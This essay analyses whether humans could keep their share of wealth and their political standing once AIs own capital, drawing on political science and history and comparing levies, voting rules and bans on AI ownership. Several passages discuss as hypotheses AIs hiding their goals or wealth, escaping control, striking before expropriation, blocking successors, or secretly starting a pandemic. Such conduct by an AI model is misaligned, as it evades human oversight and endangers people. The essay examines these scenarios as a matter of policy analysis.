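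The princes became more like such shareholders after independence. They gave up their states, and in return India's constitution guaranteed them yearly payments known as privy purses. These were a tiny part of the national budget. When the government tried to end them by decree in 1970, the Supreme Court stopped it. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi then won a large majority and abolished the payments by constitutional amendment in 1971. The economy did not collapse, the princes kept much of their private property, and few voters felt that their own property was in danger. So a small, idle group with a written guarantee can lose part of its income even when taking it brings the government very little.

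A group's security can change a lot while its share stays small, as the history of small countries shows. Luxembourg has always had a tiny part of the world's wealth. Germany occupied it in both world wars, but no neighbour threatens it now. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 disappeared, 50 of them by violence. She has since written that up to 1945 a state vanished about once every three years, although there were far fewer states then. After 1945 violent state death almost stopped, with exceptions such as South Vietnam in 1975.

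Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States backed with its power. Before 1945, states that lay between two rivals were most at risk, since each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Human property could be at similar risk if two groups of AIs were competing for the same land or energy, since even an AI that would rather leave humans alone might seize their property to keep it from a rival. Fazal also found that after 1945 stronger states often replaced a weaker country's government instead of annexing it. Similarly, humans might keep legal title to their property while AIs decided who managed it.

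### Acting before the balance shifts

Two sides could both prefer peace to war and still fight, if one of them expects to become weaker. The political scientist Robert Powell explained why in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose humans and AI owners are dividing wealth worth 100, of which 10 exists now and 90 will arrive later. A war now would destroy a fifth of the total and give humans a 60% chance of winning the rest, so fighting is worth 48 to them. AI owners could offer them 50, which would leave both sides better off than a war.

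But the AI owners would have to keep the promise after they had become stronger. They can hand over at most 10 today. If humans wait until their chance of winning is 5%, fighting over the remaining 90 will be worth less than 4 to them, and the AI owners will have no need to give them more. Humans can therefore expect less than 14 in total, so they do better to fight now, even though the war would waste 20.

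Humans could act early without weapons, by using the governments they still controlled to confiscate AI property or forbid AIs to own any. AIs that expected this would have reason to hide their wealth or attack first. Human property could therefore be in most danger while humans still held a large share of wealth, because they would still be a threat and there would be more to take from them.

Powell's argument is also a problem for Assadi's. Assadi expects AIs that will become obsolete to defend everyone's property, because they will need the same protection later. But an AI that expects to grow weaker could instead take what it can while it is still strong, or stop anyone from building its successor. It will defend property only if it believes the rules will still protect it after it has lost its power, and in Powell's argument the weakening side cannot rely on that.

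A slow decline in the human share is easier to manage than a sudden one. With a growth gap of 5 percentage points, the share falls by at most 1.25 points a year. If AI owners hold half of all wealth and their half grows 8% a year, they gain 4% of all wealth annually, which is more than enough to compensate humans for the fall. They could repeat such payments every year, so no one would have to trust a distant promise. A new weapon that removed most of humanity's power in a month would leave no time for such payments. Assadi likewise thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful and separate society of AIs appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI join mixed organisations over a long period.

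## Whether a small share costs humans their political standing

Any bargain that protects human property depends on a law that whoever controls the legislature can repeal. *Political standing* is the power to take part in making the rules one lives under and to have one's rights enforced. Trammell and Patel remark in passing that if a few people owned most capital, political and military power would become worryingly concentrated too. The same could happen if AIs owned it. But a group can sometimes hold wealth without political power, or power without the most wealth. White South Africans gave up political control in 1994 and kept most of the country's land and companies. Britain's landowners kept a veto over legislation long after industry had overtaken farming.

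### What a lobbying budget buys

Some political spending, such as paying a lawyer to draft a bill, buys the same thing whatever rivals spend. But much of the money goes on things in fixed supply, above all officials' time and voters' attention. Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and spend $10 billion a year on lobbying. If AI owners spend the same fraction of their wealth, and each side gets legislators' meeting hours in proportion to its spending, humans get 99% of the hours. If human wealth then grows at 3% a year and AI owners' wealth at 8%, as in the earlier example, after 184 years humans spend $2.5 trillion a year and get 1% of the hours, because AI owners spend nearly $250 trillion. If humans had kept their budget at $10 billion, they would get about 0.004%.

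Wealth decides less in real politics than it would in an auction. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found little relation between a side's resources and whether it won. Most issues had rich and poor groups on both sides, and whoever defended existing law usually had the advantage. That would help humans as long as existing law protected them. Money also matters less once voters know the candidates. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026) gives the example of New York's recent mayoral election, which Andrew Cuomo lost despite his rich supporters.

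AI owners might also disagree among themselves. One commenter under Gelman's post guesses that a proposal gets onto the political agenda only if some faction of the richest 1% supports it, and that ordinary voters then help decide between the factions. If politics worked that way among AI owners, humans could often be on the winning side, but a proposal that only humans wanted would not get onto the agenda.

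### Whose opinions American policy follows

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure political influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

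They then asked how strongly each group's support predicted that a change would happen, first alone and then with the other two held constant.

| Whose support | Estimate alone | Estimate with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| People at the 50th percentile | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| People at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Middle-income opinion predicts policy fairly well on its own, but its estimated effect drops to almost zero once the model includes the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and get what they want mainly when richer people want it too. Even the full model explains only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes.

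The two income groups nearly always agree, which makes their influence hard to separate. Across the questions, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page estimated that part of this came from errors common to both measures, and correcting for those errors lowered the correlation to 0.78. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that this was still too high for the method to work. In his simulated data, middle-income people had an influence of about 0.4 and the affluent 0.76, but the method estimated middle-income influence at practically zero in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens (2016) replied that the correlation gave no reason to doubt the published margins of error and that Bashir's simulation was flawed.

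Bashir also found that majorities of the rich and the middle disagreed on only 185 questions, and that the middle got its way on 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reported in 2017 that the rich won slightly more often than the middle, but not by a statistically significant margin. They found little sign that the rich won mainly on conservative economic policies such as tax cuts. The poor did somewhat worse, mostly because the other two groups could block changes that the poor wanted.

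Peter Enns made a related argument in 2015, which he called "coincidental representation". He took the 18% of questions on which support among the affluent and the middle differed by more than ten percentage points, and estimated what would have happened if the government had ignored the affluent and followed the middle as closely as it had followed them. The predicted outcomes hardly changed, because both groups tended to like the same proposals best. *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens, 2015) replied that people can get the policy they want without having caused it. It also reported that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get the policies they strongly favoured. *Reconsidering the Middle* (Enns, 2015) answered that this result came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

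Enns's point is much less reassuring for humans among AIs than for middle-class Americans. A teacher and a surgeon both want clean water, safe streets and hospitals, so a government that listened only to the surgeon would still do a lot for the teacher. AIs that own wealth may need none of these things. If their policy opinions correlated only weakly with those of humans, humans would have to rely on their own influence.

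The newest criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, which kept only proposals where income groups differed by more than ten points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this step can hide influence through *Simpson's paradox*, where a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

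| Proposals | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Ones the rich like more | 20% | 35% |
| Ones the rich like more | 40% | 45% |
| Ones the poor like more | 60% | 30% |
| Ones the poor like more | 80% | 40% |

Within each kind of proposal, a 20-point increase in support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. But the best-fitting straight line through all four rows is flat, so an analyst who combined them would conclude that poor people's opinions make no difference.

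In Gilens's data, the estimated influence on policy was 0.02 for people at the 10th percentile of income and 0.46 for people at the 90th. When Enns added a variable for which group liked each proposal more, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. He warns against reading these as equal influence, because in simulations where the government listened only to the affluent, or only to the poor, the corrected methods still showed influence for both groups. He also argues that the 2014 results depend heavily on Gilens and Page's estimate of shared survey error, which he thinks is too high. The data can't show which income group policy follows. Enns did find that policy responded to the opinion of the public as a whole at least as strongly as to business groups.

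None of this measures the influence of very rich people. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the pay of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. He thinks the superrich probably have undue influence. Gelman finds it hard to believe that influence does not rise a lot between the 90th and the 100th percentile, and doubts that Enns's correction changes the political conclusion much. Owners of 99% of the world's wealth would be further from the teachers in wealth than any billionaire is, so neither Gilens's near-zero estimate nor the criticism of it is much evidence of how humans would fare against them.

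### Governments that live on someone else's money

Countries with large resource revenues offer another kind of evidence, because their governments need little from most citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. The more a country relied on exporting oil or minerals, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce public pressure for democracy, oil money pays for security forces, and oil-based growth does not bring the education and skilled jobs that usually go with democracy.

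Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons may get the cause backwards. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it never built any other industry. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for rising resource income to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries, largely in the 1970s. They looked separately at the years after that change and found harm to democracy in the same data.

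If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on who receives the money. A government that owned the main AI systems, or took most of their profits, would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is based on this comparison. A government that relied on taxes from independent AI owners would have to consider what those owners wanted.

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that European rulers gave taxpayers a voice partly because some of them could hide or move their wealth. People with movable goods got better terms than landowners, who could do neither with their land. In a fast-growing economy, AIs that own capital could move it abroad within a year or so, while humans cannot move their homes or farmland. A government that needs revenue might therefore become very accountable to the AIs rather than to humans.

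Many people would already live in established democracies when the AI wealth arrived, an advantage that most citizens of oil states lacked when their countries found oil. Norway, Britain and the Netherlands were established democracies when they found large reserves of oil or gas, and all three stayed democratic. But their governments still drew most of their revenue from other sources, including people's wages, so these cases are weak evidence about a government that could do without human taxpayers.

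### How Britain's landowners lost their veto

Before 1832, British landowners dominated both houses of Parliament. They sat in the House of Lords by inheritance and controlled many seats in the House of Commons, including some with almost no constituents. Old Sarum, a deserted hill, sent two members while Manchester sent none. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished the worst of these seats and gave the vote to roughly one in five men in England and Wales. A second act in 1867 gave the vote to many urban workers, and the secret ballot of 1872 stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted. A third act in 1884 extended similar voting rules to the countryside, after which about 60% of men could vote.

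Landowners still kept much of their power. Aristocrats held just over half of Cabinet posts between 1868 and 1886, about half between 1886 and 1916, and under a quarter over the next two decades, by W. L. Guttsman's count in *The British Political Elite* (1963). The Lords could also veto any bill. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a budget that raised taxes on high incomes and inheritances and took 20% of future gains in land values. The Lords rejected it by 350 votes to 75, despite a long-standing convention of leaving budgets to the Commons.

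The government fought two elections over the issue in 1910 and stayed in office. The Parliament Act of 1911 then ended the Lords' veto over money bills and limited their power over most other bills to a delay of about two years. The Lords accepted it by 131 votes to 114, after learning that the King had promised to appoint enough new lords to outvote them. The land taxes raised very little, and Parliament repealed them in 1920.

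Whether landowners' economic decline came before their political decline depends on how we measure economic decline. Farmland's share of national wealth began shrinking in the eighteenth century, well over a hundred years before the House of Lords lost its veto. Farm rents began to fall only in the late 1870s, about thirty years before the Parliament Act removed the veto but more than forty years after the first Reform Act. Landowners therefore began to lose political power while they were still growing richer. This fits the view that political standing follows a group's share of wealth more than its absolute holdings. But Parliament was under other pressures too. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fear of revolution drove the extension of the vote, and Bristol and Nottingham had serious riots in 1831.

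The British case also gives some support to Beren's expectation that human political power will last longer than human economic power. At a growth gap of 30 points, the human share of wealth would fall from 99% to 1% in roughly the time between the fall in rents and the Parliament Act. If constitutions kept changing at their usual pace, humans could own 1% of all wealth and still hold every vote and every public office.

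Humans with a small share of wealth might find their political power hard to use. The House of Lords lost its veto less than two years after using it to protect its members' fortunes from tax. A human legislature that taxed wealthy AIs heavily to support its own voters would be in a similar position, with a small part of the world's wealth and a legal claim on the rest. The comparison overstates the risk in one respect, because more than seven million electors could vote against the Lords, while AIs without votes would have to use money, their roles as advisers to humans, or illegal means.

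### Votes that do not depend on wealth

Under *one person, one vote*, a cleaner's vote counts as much as a billionaire's. If only humans could vote, they would hold all the votes however small their share of wealth became. Parliaments can also limit how much money affects elections. Britain capped candidates' spending in 1883, and by the usual estimates their total spending fell from about £1.7 million at the 1880 election to about £1 million in 1885, even though the electorate had grown by more than half. Such a cap matters most to a group with little wealth, because it limits what richer rivals can spend.

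If AIs also had one vote each and outnumbered humans, humans would be a minority of voters. Some federations protect small members by giving them more weight than their populations alone would justify. Every US state has two senators, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many as California, with about 39 million. Frances Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer show in *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999) that small states also receive more federal money per person. In the European Parliament, Malta has 6 of the 720 seats and Germany has 96. A Maltese member represents around 90,000 people, and a German one nearly ten times as many.

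Extra seats give a small group a voice but do not let it block decisions. Malta has about 0.12% of the European Union's people and 0.8% of the seats in its Parliament, where the other members can outvote it. It is better protected in the Council, where national governments meet, because tax proposals there need unanimous approval and Malta alone can block them. Small groups can also be divided. Small American states, for example, do not vote as a bloc, since Vermont and Wyoming agree on very little. If humans had 2% of the seats in a mixed legislature and disagreed among themselves as much as they do now, they could not count on those seats even to win close votes.

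These protections last only if the larger members cannot abolish them. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and changing the European treaties requires every country's agreement. The Lords had no such guarantee. Majorities can also weaken a protection without repealing it. In 1889 Congress admitted the Dakota Territory as two states, which gave the area four senators instead of two. Republicans expected to win both states. Each older state kept its two seats, but those seats were now a smaller share of the Senate.

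### Voters who can be copied

The King's promise in 1911 worked because he could create voters. AIs could create more voters like themselves, and much faster. If a country had 200 million human voters and one million AI voters, and the number of AI voters doubled every month, AIs would be the majority within eight months.

| Months | AI voters | Human share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.5% |
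| 4 | 16 million | 93% |
| 8 | 256 million | 44% |
| 12 | 4.1 billion | 5% |
| 15 | 33 billion | 0.6% |

Humans could not quickly add voters of their own, because a child born today cannot vote for about 18 years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021).

Copying would also let people buy votes without bribing anyone. Suppose hosting a copy cost $20 a month, which is what Barnett thought GPT-4o might earn. Running 200 million copies for a single election day would then cost about $133 million. Americans spent roughly $15 billion on the 2024 federal elections. If the number of copies a group could run depended on its wealth, its share of votes would come to resemble its share of wealth, and an equal vote would no longer protect the poorer group.

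A law could require an AI to divide its vote among its copies. If an AI made nine copies of itself, each of the ten would then have a tenth of a vote. But its owner or creator could make nine slightly different AIs instead, and officials would have to decide how different two systems must be to count as separate voters. A simpler rule would fix each group's share of the vote, for example half for humans and half for AIs. With 200 million humans and 200 billion AIs, one human vote would then count as much as 1,000 AI votes. A Wyoming resident has about 67 times as much representation in the Senate as a California resident, and many Americans already consider that unfair.

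Protecting human standing by giving AIs less than a full vote wrongs nobody if AIs have no experiences or interests of their own, but it makes them lesser citizens if they are persons. Denying AIs the vote altogether avoids the problem of copying, but the same objection applies more strongly, and AI owners then have a reason to seek influence in less visible ways.

### Whether standing matters to people who are safe and rich

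Suppose AIs ruled well, and humans had long, healthy and comfortable lives but no say in government. Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) gives one reason to think they would still lack something. Anderson argues that egalitarians should care less about compensating people for bad luck and more about ending oppression, so that people can treat one another as equals. This requires everyone to have effective access to what they need to function as human beings, as participants in the economy and as citizens.

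Anderson does not require equal incomes. How much inequality she accepts depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into higher status or influence over elections. She could therefore accept a small human share of wealth if laws kept AI wealth out of politics, but not if that wealth bought control of the government. Either way, her standard would be hard to meet in a fully automated economy, because humans would no longer take part in production as equals, even if they kept the vote.

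Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) locates the harm in being at someone else's mercy. A slave with a kind master may never suffer a beating or receive an unwelcome order. Yet the master could change his mind tomorrow, so the slave has reason to watch his moods and flatter him. Pettit calls this *domination* and thinks it makes a person unfree even if the master never interferes. A law or institution that the slave could use to stop the master would help.

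Bales, who uses Pettit's account, points out that power over others is not always domination. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and it serves their interests. But AIs with enough economic and military power to control humans would plausibly dominate them even if they never used that power. Bales allows that AIs might prevent this by building institutions that limit what any of them could do to humans, or that make their power legitimate.

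Critics of Pettit reply that people should care about how likely interference is, not whether it is possible. Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter have defended versions of this view. On this view, a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom. Thomas Simpson makes a different objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Enough people acting together could overpower any individual, so if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody could ever be free. Pettit can answer that an unorganised crowd is not an agent and so cannot be anyone's master, but that would do little to reassure humans if AIs could organise in seconds.

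Many people already live well without a vote. More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals, who cannot vote in national elections. Many have good jobs and homes, and some never apply for citizenship even when they qualify, apparently because they don't think a say in Swiss politics is worth the trouble of getting it. Someone who thinks absolute wealth matters more than relative wealth could make the same argument about a rich human minority under competent AI rule. If the courts protect its property and its streets are safe, the minority may have everything that most of its members want.

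But foreigners in Switzerland have other protections. They can go home, their own governments can complain on their behalf, and treaties give many of them a right to stay and work. Swiss voters also live under the same laws as foreigners, breathe the same air and use the same hospitals. Humans under AI rule might have no other country to go to and no rulers who shared their needs. If the AIs stopped enforcing humans' rights, a comfortable income would not give humans any way to object.

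## What to guarantee: an amount, a share or a standing

Humans still write the laws, so they could guarantee themselves something before AIs own much. A law could guarantee every person a fixed sum of money, a fixed basket of goods, or the use of some land and energy. It could also guarantee humanity a fixed share of all wealth, or rights that do not depend on wealth, such as a vote. None of these guarantees would help against AIs that ignored the law altogether, but if AIs mostly obeyed it, each guarantee would protect humans from a different danger.

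| Guarantee | Danger it answers | What it leaves open | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of money | Having no income | Rising prices, repeal, loss of influence | A payment is late or short |
| A basket of goods | Rising prices | Repeal, loss of influence, goods invented later | The payment no longer buys the basket |
| Reserved land and energy | Rising prices of fixed-supply goods | Seizure, loss of influence | Someone else builds on the land or uses the power |
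| A share of all wealth | Dilution, and the loss of control that follows it | Seizure, inequality among humans | The share falls in accounts that include all AI wealth |
| Rights that do not depend on wealth | Loss of political standing, unprotected property | Rising prices, poverty | A court refuses a case, or a vote no longer changes anything |

### Promises that fail in different ways

People can easily check whether they have received a guaranteed sum of money, but the sum can lose its value without anyone breaking the promise. If prices rise by 3% a year, $20,000 buys less than a quarter as much after fifty years. People may also be unable to stop a breach they notice. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of the state's oil fund since 1976, but it does not guarantee residents' yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so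 each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto.

A promised basket of goods moves the risk of rising prices to whoever pays for it. A basket might cost $20,000 a year, including $1,000 for goods in fixed supply. If the prices of those goods rise with AI wealth at 8% a year and other prices stay the same, its annual cost reaches about $74,000 after fifty years and $3 million after a hundred. Human wealth that grows at 3% a year multiplies only about twentyfold in a century, so a government that could tax only humans would eventually have to break the promise. Baskets also go out of date, since one drawn up in 1900 would have included lamp oil but no antibiotics.

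If land and energy are reserved for people, nobody has to pay a rising bill. The 0.05% of Earth's sunlight needed to grow everyone's food would be a small reserve, and satellite pictures would show whether AI owners had built on it. But people might sell the reserved land. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided Native American tribes' common land into family plots. The US government opened much of the rest to settlers, and many families sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. A lasting reserve would need a ban on sales, which some owners would resent.

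If humans are guaranteed a fixed share of all wealth, their wealth grows with AI wealth, so they could keep bidding for goods in fixed supply and would keep some control over what the economy produces. A share is also the hardest guarantee to check, because some AI wealth may go uncounted. If humans own 10 units and official accounts put all wealth at 100, the human share appears to be 10%. If AIs hold another 25 units that the accounts have missed, the share is 8%.

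Rights don't provide income, but they can protect promises that do. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal and can be changed only with a popular vote, and the principal has survived. The dividend had no such protection, so one governor could halve it.

### The levy that holds a share steady

The formula for the human share assumed that no wealth passed between humans and AIs. Now suppose that a fraction t of AI-owned wealth passes to humans each year and that humans save all of it. As before, H is human wealth, which grows at the rate h without the levy, and A is AI-owned wealth, which grows at the rate a. With the levy, their growth rates are

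human wealth: h + t × A/H

AI-owned wealth: a − t.

The human share stops changing when these two rates are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

t × (1 + A/H) = a − h.

The right-hand side is the growth gap. On the left, 1 + A/H is total wealth divided by human wealth, or 1 divided by the human share. Therefore

human share = t / growth gap.

The human share falls towards this level if it is above it and rises towards it if it is below. When t is at least as large as the gap, the human share rises towards 100%.

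If AI wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, an annual levy of 0.5% on AI wealth holds the human share at 10%. Suppose humans own 100 units and AIs own 900. In a year, human wealth grows by 3% to 103, and AI wealth by 8% to 972. The levy moves 0.5% of the original 900, or 4.5 units, from AIs to humans. Humans then have 107.5 units out of 1,075, which is still 10%.

| Human share to be held | Yearly levy with a gap of 1 point | 5 points | 30 points |
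|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 15% |

A small levy makes little difference at first, because AIs own so little. If humans begin with 99% of all wealth and the gap is 5 points, a levy of 0.5% delays the date when their share falls to half from year 92 to about year 105. After 200 years, though, they still have about 11%, compared with less than half a percent without it.

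If humans spend the whole levy, their share of wealth keeps falling. The levy slows the growth of AI wealth, which narrows the gap in growth rates from 5 percentage points to 4.5, so the human share reaches 1% after about 204 years instead of 184. By then, each year the levy pays humans about half the value of everything they own. They could live very well on it, and their income would keep up with AI wealth and so with the price of land. But they would depend on a payment that someone else could stop. If they save half the levy and spend the rest, their share settles at just over 5%.

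A single large transfer does not stop dilution either. If humans and AIs each own half of all wealth and AIs hand over half of theirs, the human share rises to 75%. If AI wealth then grows 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, the human share is back at 50% after 22 years. With a gap of 30 points, this takes less than four years.

### Collecting it

To avoid a levy on AIs alone, AIs that own assets might register them in the names of willing humans. A flat tax on everybody's wealth would solve this problem. If a government took 0.5% of all wealth and divided the money equally among humans, humans as a group would get back what they had paid plus everything the AIs had paid. The result would be the same as a levy on AIs alone, except that it would also move wealth from rich humans to poor ones. Officials would need to know who was human, but not which assets belonged to AIs.

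They would still have to find the assets and put a value on them. A company could pay in shares instead of cash. If it handed over one share in every 200 each year, it would pay 0.5% no matter how much it was worth. This works less well for an AI that owns machines directly.

Owners can also move, and Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile, partly because factories will no longer need to be near skilled workers. Some factories could operate in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes. Today large countries can easily put pressure on tax havens because the havens' own economies are small. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments from the US to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. In an automated world, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others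 combined and become too powerful to punish. Trammell and Patel see a "tenuous hope" in AI that could monitor tax agreements and make threats of punishment believable.

Even a levy that nobody could escape would slow growth if it moved wealth to people whose wealth grows more slowly. In the example with 100 and 900 units, both groups' wealth grows at 7.5% a year with the levy, while the economy without it would eventually grow at nearly 8%. After a century at those two rates, the economy with the levy would be about 40% smaller. Humans would still be far richer with the levy, because their wealth would grow at 7.5% a year instead of 3%.

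The levy might also discourage saving. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that a worldwide capital tax would stop owners from moving their money to avoid it but could not make them save. In his model, people save only if they earn a certain return after tax, perhaps 3 to 5% a year. If they require 4% and a tax takes a fifth of all returns, capital has to earn 5% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. The remaining owners still earn 4% after tax, so workers bear the tax. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the economy shrinks.

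This objection is serious while many people live on wages, but weaker in a fully automated economy, where there are hardly any wages left to cut. If owners earn 40% a year and need only 4% to keep saving, a levy of 0.5% will not stop them from saving. Albrecht doubts that returns could stay so high. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear, so machines would have to earn about 33% before adding more was worthwhile. If he is right, growth will slow and human work may keep some of its value. A levy that leads AIs to save less would at least narrow the growth gap.

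Albrecht notes that governments could tax consumption instead. In an addendum to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in an automated economy. But an AI that spent very little would owe almost no tax, and its wealth would grow fastest.

AI owners would also have good reason to get the levy repealed, since after a century they would be about 65% richer without it. Humans with a tenth of all wealth could not outspend them on lobbying, so the levy would need protection that does not depend on money, such as the veto that each EU country has over tax proposals. If the levy were repealed anyway, humans who had saved the money from it would still have their savings, and with a gap of 5 points their share of wealth would take 48 years to fall from 10% to 1%. Humans who had spent the money would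 lose most of their income at once.

### Taxing resources and making owners spend

A tax on land and other natural resources would avoid both slower growth and capital flight, but Trammell and Patel object that these resources earn only about 5% of income, too little for the tax to keep inequality in check. Officials also find it hard to separate a field's value from that of its irrigation system.

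But 5% of a very large economy would be a lot for humans. In the example where they own 1% of all wealth after 184 years, total wealth has grown about 25,000-fold. If income has grown in step, a tax that took everything resources earned would bring in 1,250 times today's total income, or five times what humans would earn on their own property. The tax guarantees a share of income instead of a share of wealth. That share would rise if resources became scarcer, and would fall only if AIs used land, minerals and sunlight in space that nobody taxed.

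Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich owners to spend. US law already makes charitable foundations spend at least 5% of their assets a year, and a similar rule for individuals would stop the thriftiest owners' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Suppose humans and AIs both earn 40% a year on their wealth, but humans spend 10% of it each year and AIs spend 5%. A 10% minimum for all owners would make their wealth grow at the same rate without transferring any to humans. Trammell and Patel warn that owners would try to count investments such as research as spending. The rule would be harder to enforce on AIs, whose living costs are also productive. AIs that had to spend more might also bid up the price of things humans want.

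A *maximum* spending rate may be just as important for people. Trammell and Patel think one might become necessary to keep people from using up assets that they and their heirs will always depend on. A public fund barred from spending its principal preserves such assets for everyone. The two also favour inheritance taxes, because people care less about what they leave behind than about their own future spending, but these taxes would collect nothing from an AI that never died.

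### Keeping AIs from becoming owners

Beren proposes to prevent dilution by keeping self-supporting AIs from arising. He wants humans to keep a monopoly on long-term, independent action. Companies could still use an agent to automate a process or organise an event, but nobody could build one that pursued its own aims for years without supervision. Laws that required human approval, or systems that humans could audit, would stop the commercial development of such agents. Beren thinks this is feasible because regulation has already held back nuclear power and genetic engineering.

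If prevention worked, the human share would stay at 100%, and nobody would have to measure AI wealth. One failure would not be an immediate disaster. If humans own $500 trillion and a single AI escapes with $1 million, the AI needs about 67 years to catch up if its wealth grows 30 percentage points a year faster than theirs, and 400 years if it grows 5 points faster. But someone has to find and stop every such AI, however small. Beren hopes that obedient AIs would keep the escaped ones from gaining much power. He regards prevention as a temporary measure until people can merge with AI systems or upload their minds, though nobody knows whether either is possible.

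Barnett and Assadi object that denying AIs property gives them a reason to rebel. Barnett argues that an AI with its own goals, whose makers can alter or delete it at any time, has every reason to hide those goals and try to escape. If it could own property, it could pursue its goals openly. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could buy or make them, and it would avoid fraud because getting caught would interrupt production.

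A critic of Barnett replied that this is like giving burglars money so they don't have to break in. The critic argued that whatever limits the law sets, some AI will want something they forbid and will look for ways around them. For example, an AI that is allowed to own property could still benefit from secretly starting a pandemic, because AIs don't get sick. Barnett answered that people want different things too, and mostly live in peace because the law makes cooperation more rewarding than crime.

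Barnett's objection is weak against Beren's proposal as Beren states it, because an AI with no lasting goals of its own has no use for property. The objection is much stronger against a society that builds independent AIs and then forbids them to own anything. Such a ban leaves the AIs' goals in place but takes away their lawful means of pursuing them. Laws like Ohio's proposed ban would therefore be safer alongside limits on the AIs themselves.

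Giving AIs property rights does not prevent the dilution of humans' share of wealth. When a LessWrong reader asked Salib and Goldstein whether AIs with such rights would soon own everything, the reply was that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something. That reply concerns wages, but humans' share of wealth could still shrink if AI wealth grew faster than theirs. AI property rights could be combined with a modest levy on AI wealth, such as 0.5% a year. An AI paying that levy would still have far less reason to rebel than one that could own nothing.

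### What politicians and companies have proposed

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that the main challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" rather than encouraging growth (Fortune, 2026). Humans still hold legal title to all wealth, so recent proposals are about which humans own it.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most far-reaching one that month. His bill would require AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock when their yearly AI sales reach $200 million, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Sanders expects this to create a fund of nearly $7 trillion that pays out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per American. Seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm, would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that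 hurt the public. The bill promises an income, a share of the companies and some influence over them.

Paying out money makes it harder for the fund to keep its share. A fund that pays out 5% a year grows 5 percentage points more slowly than the holdings of an owner who earns the same return and reinvests everything, which is the same gap as in the examples above. The public's half would also shrink if companies issued new shares and the fund got none of them.

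The bill has almost no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Critics point out that Norway's fund, which Sanders admires, never owns more than 10% of a company. Others told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies offshore, the mobile capital problem that Trammell and Patel describe.

OpenAI has proposed a fund that would invest in a broad range of companies and could pay the returns to citizens, but it left open where the money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that the government tax large companies at 2.5% of their value each year, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If AIs owned those companies and humans saved the proceeds, a tax of that size would hold the human share of wealth at 50% with a gap of 5 points, but at only about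 8% with a gap of 30. If citizens spent the money, the tax would support their income but not their share of wealth.

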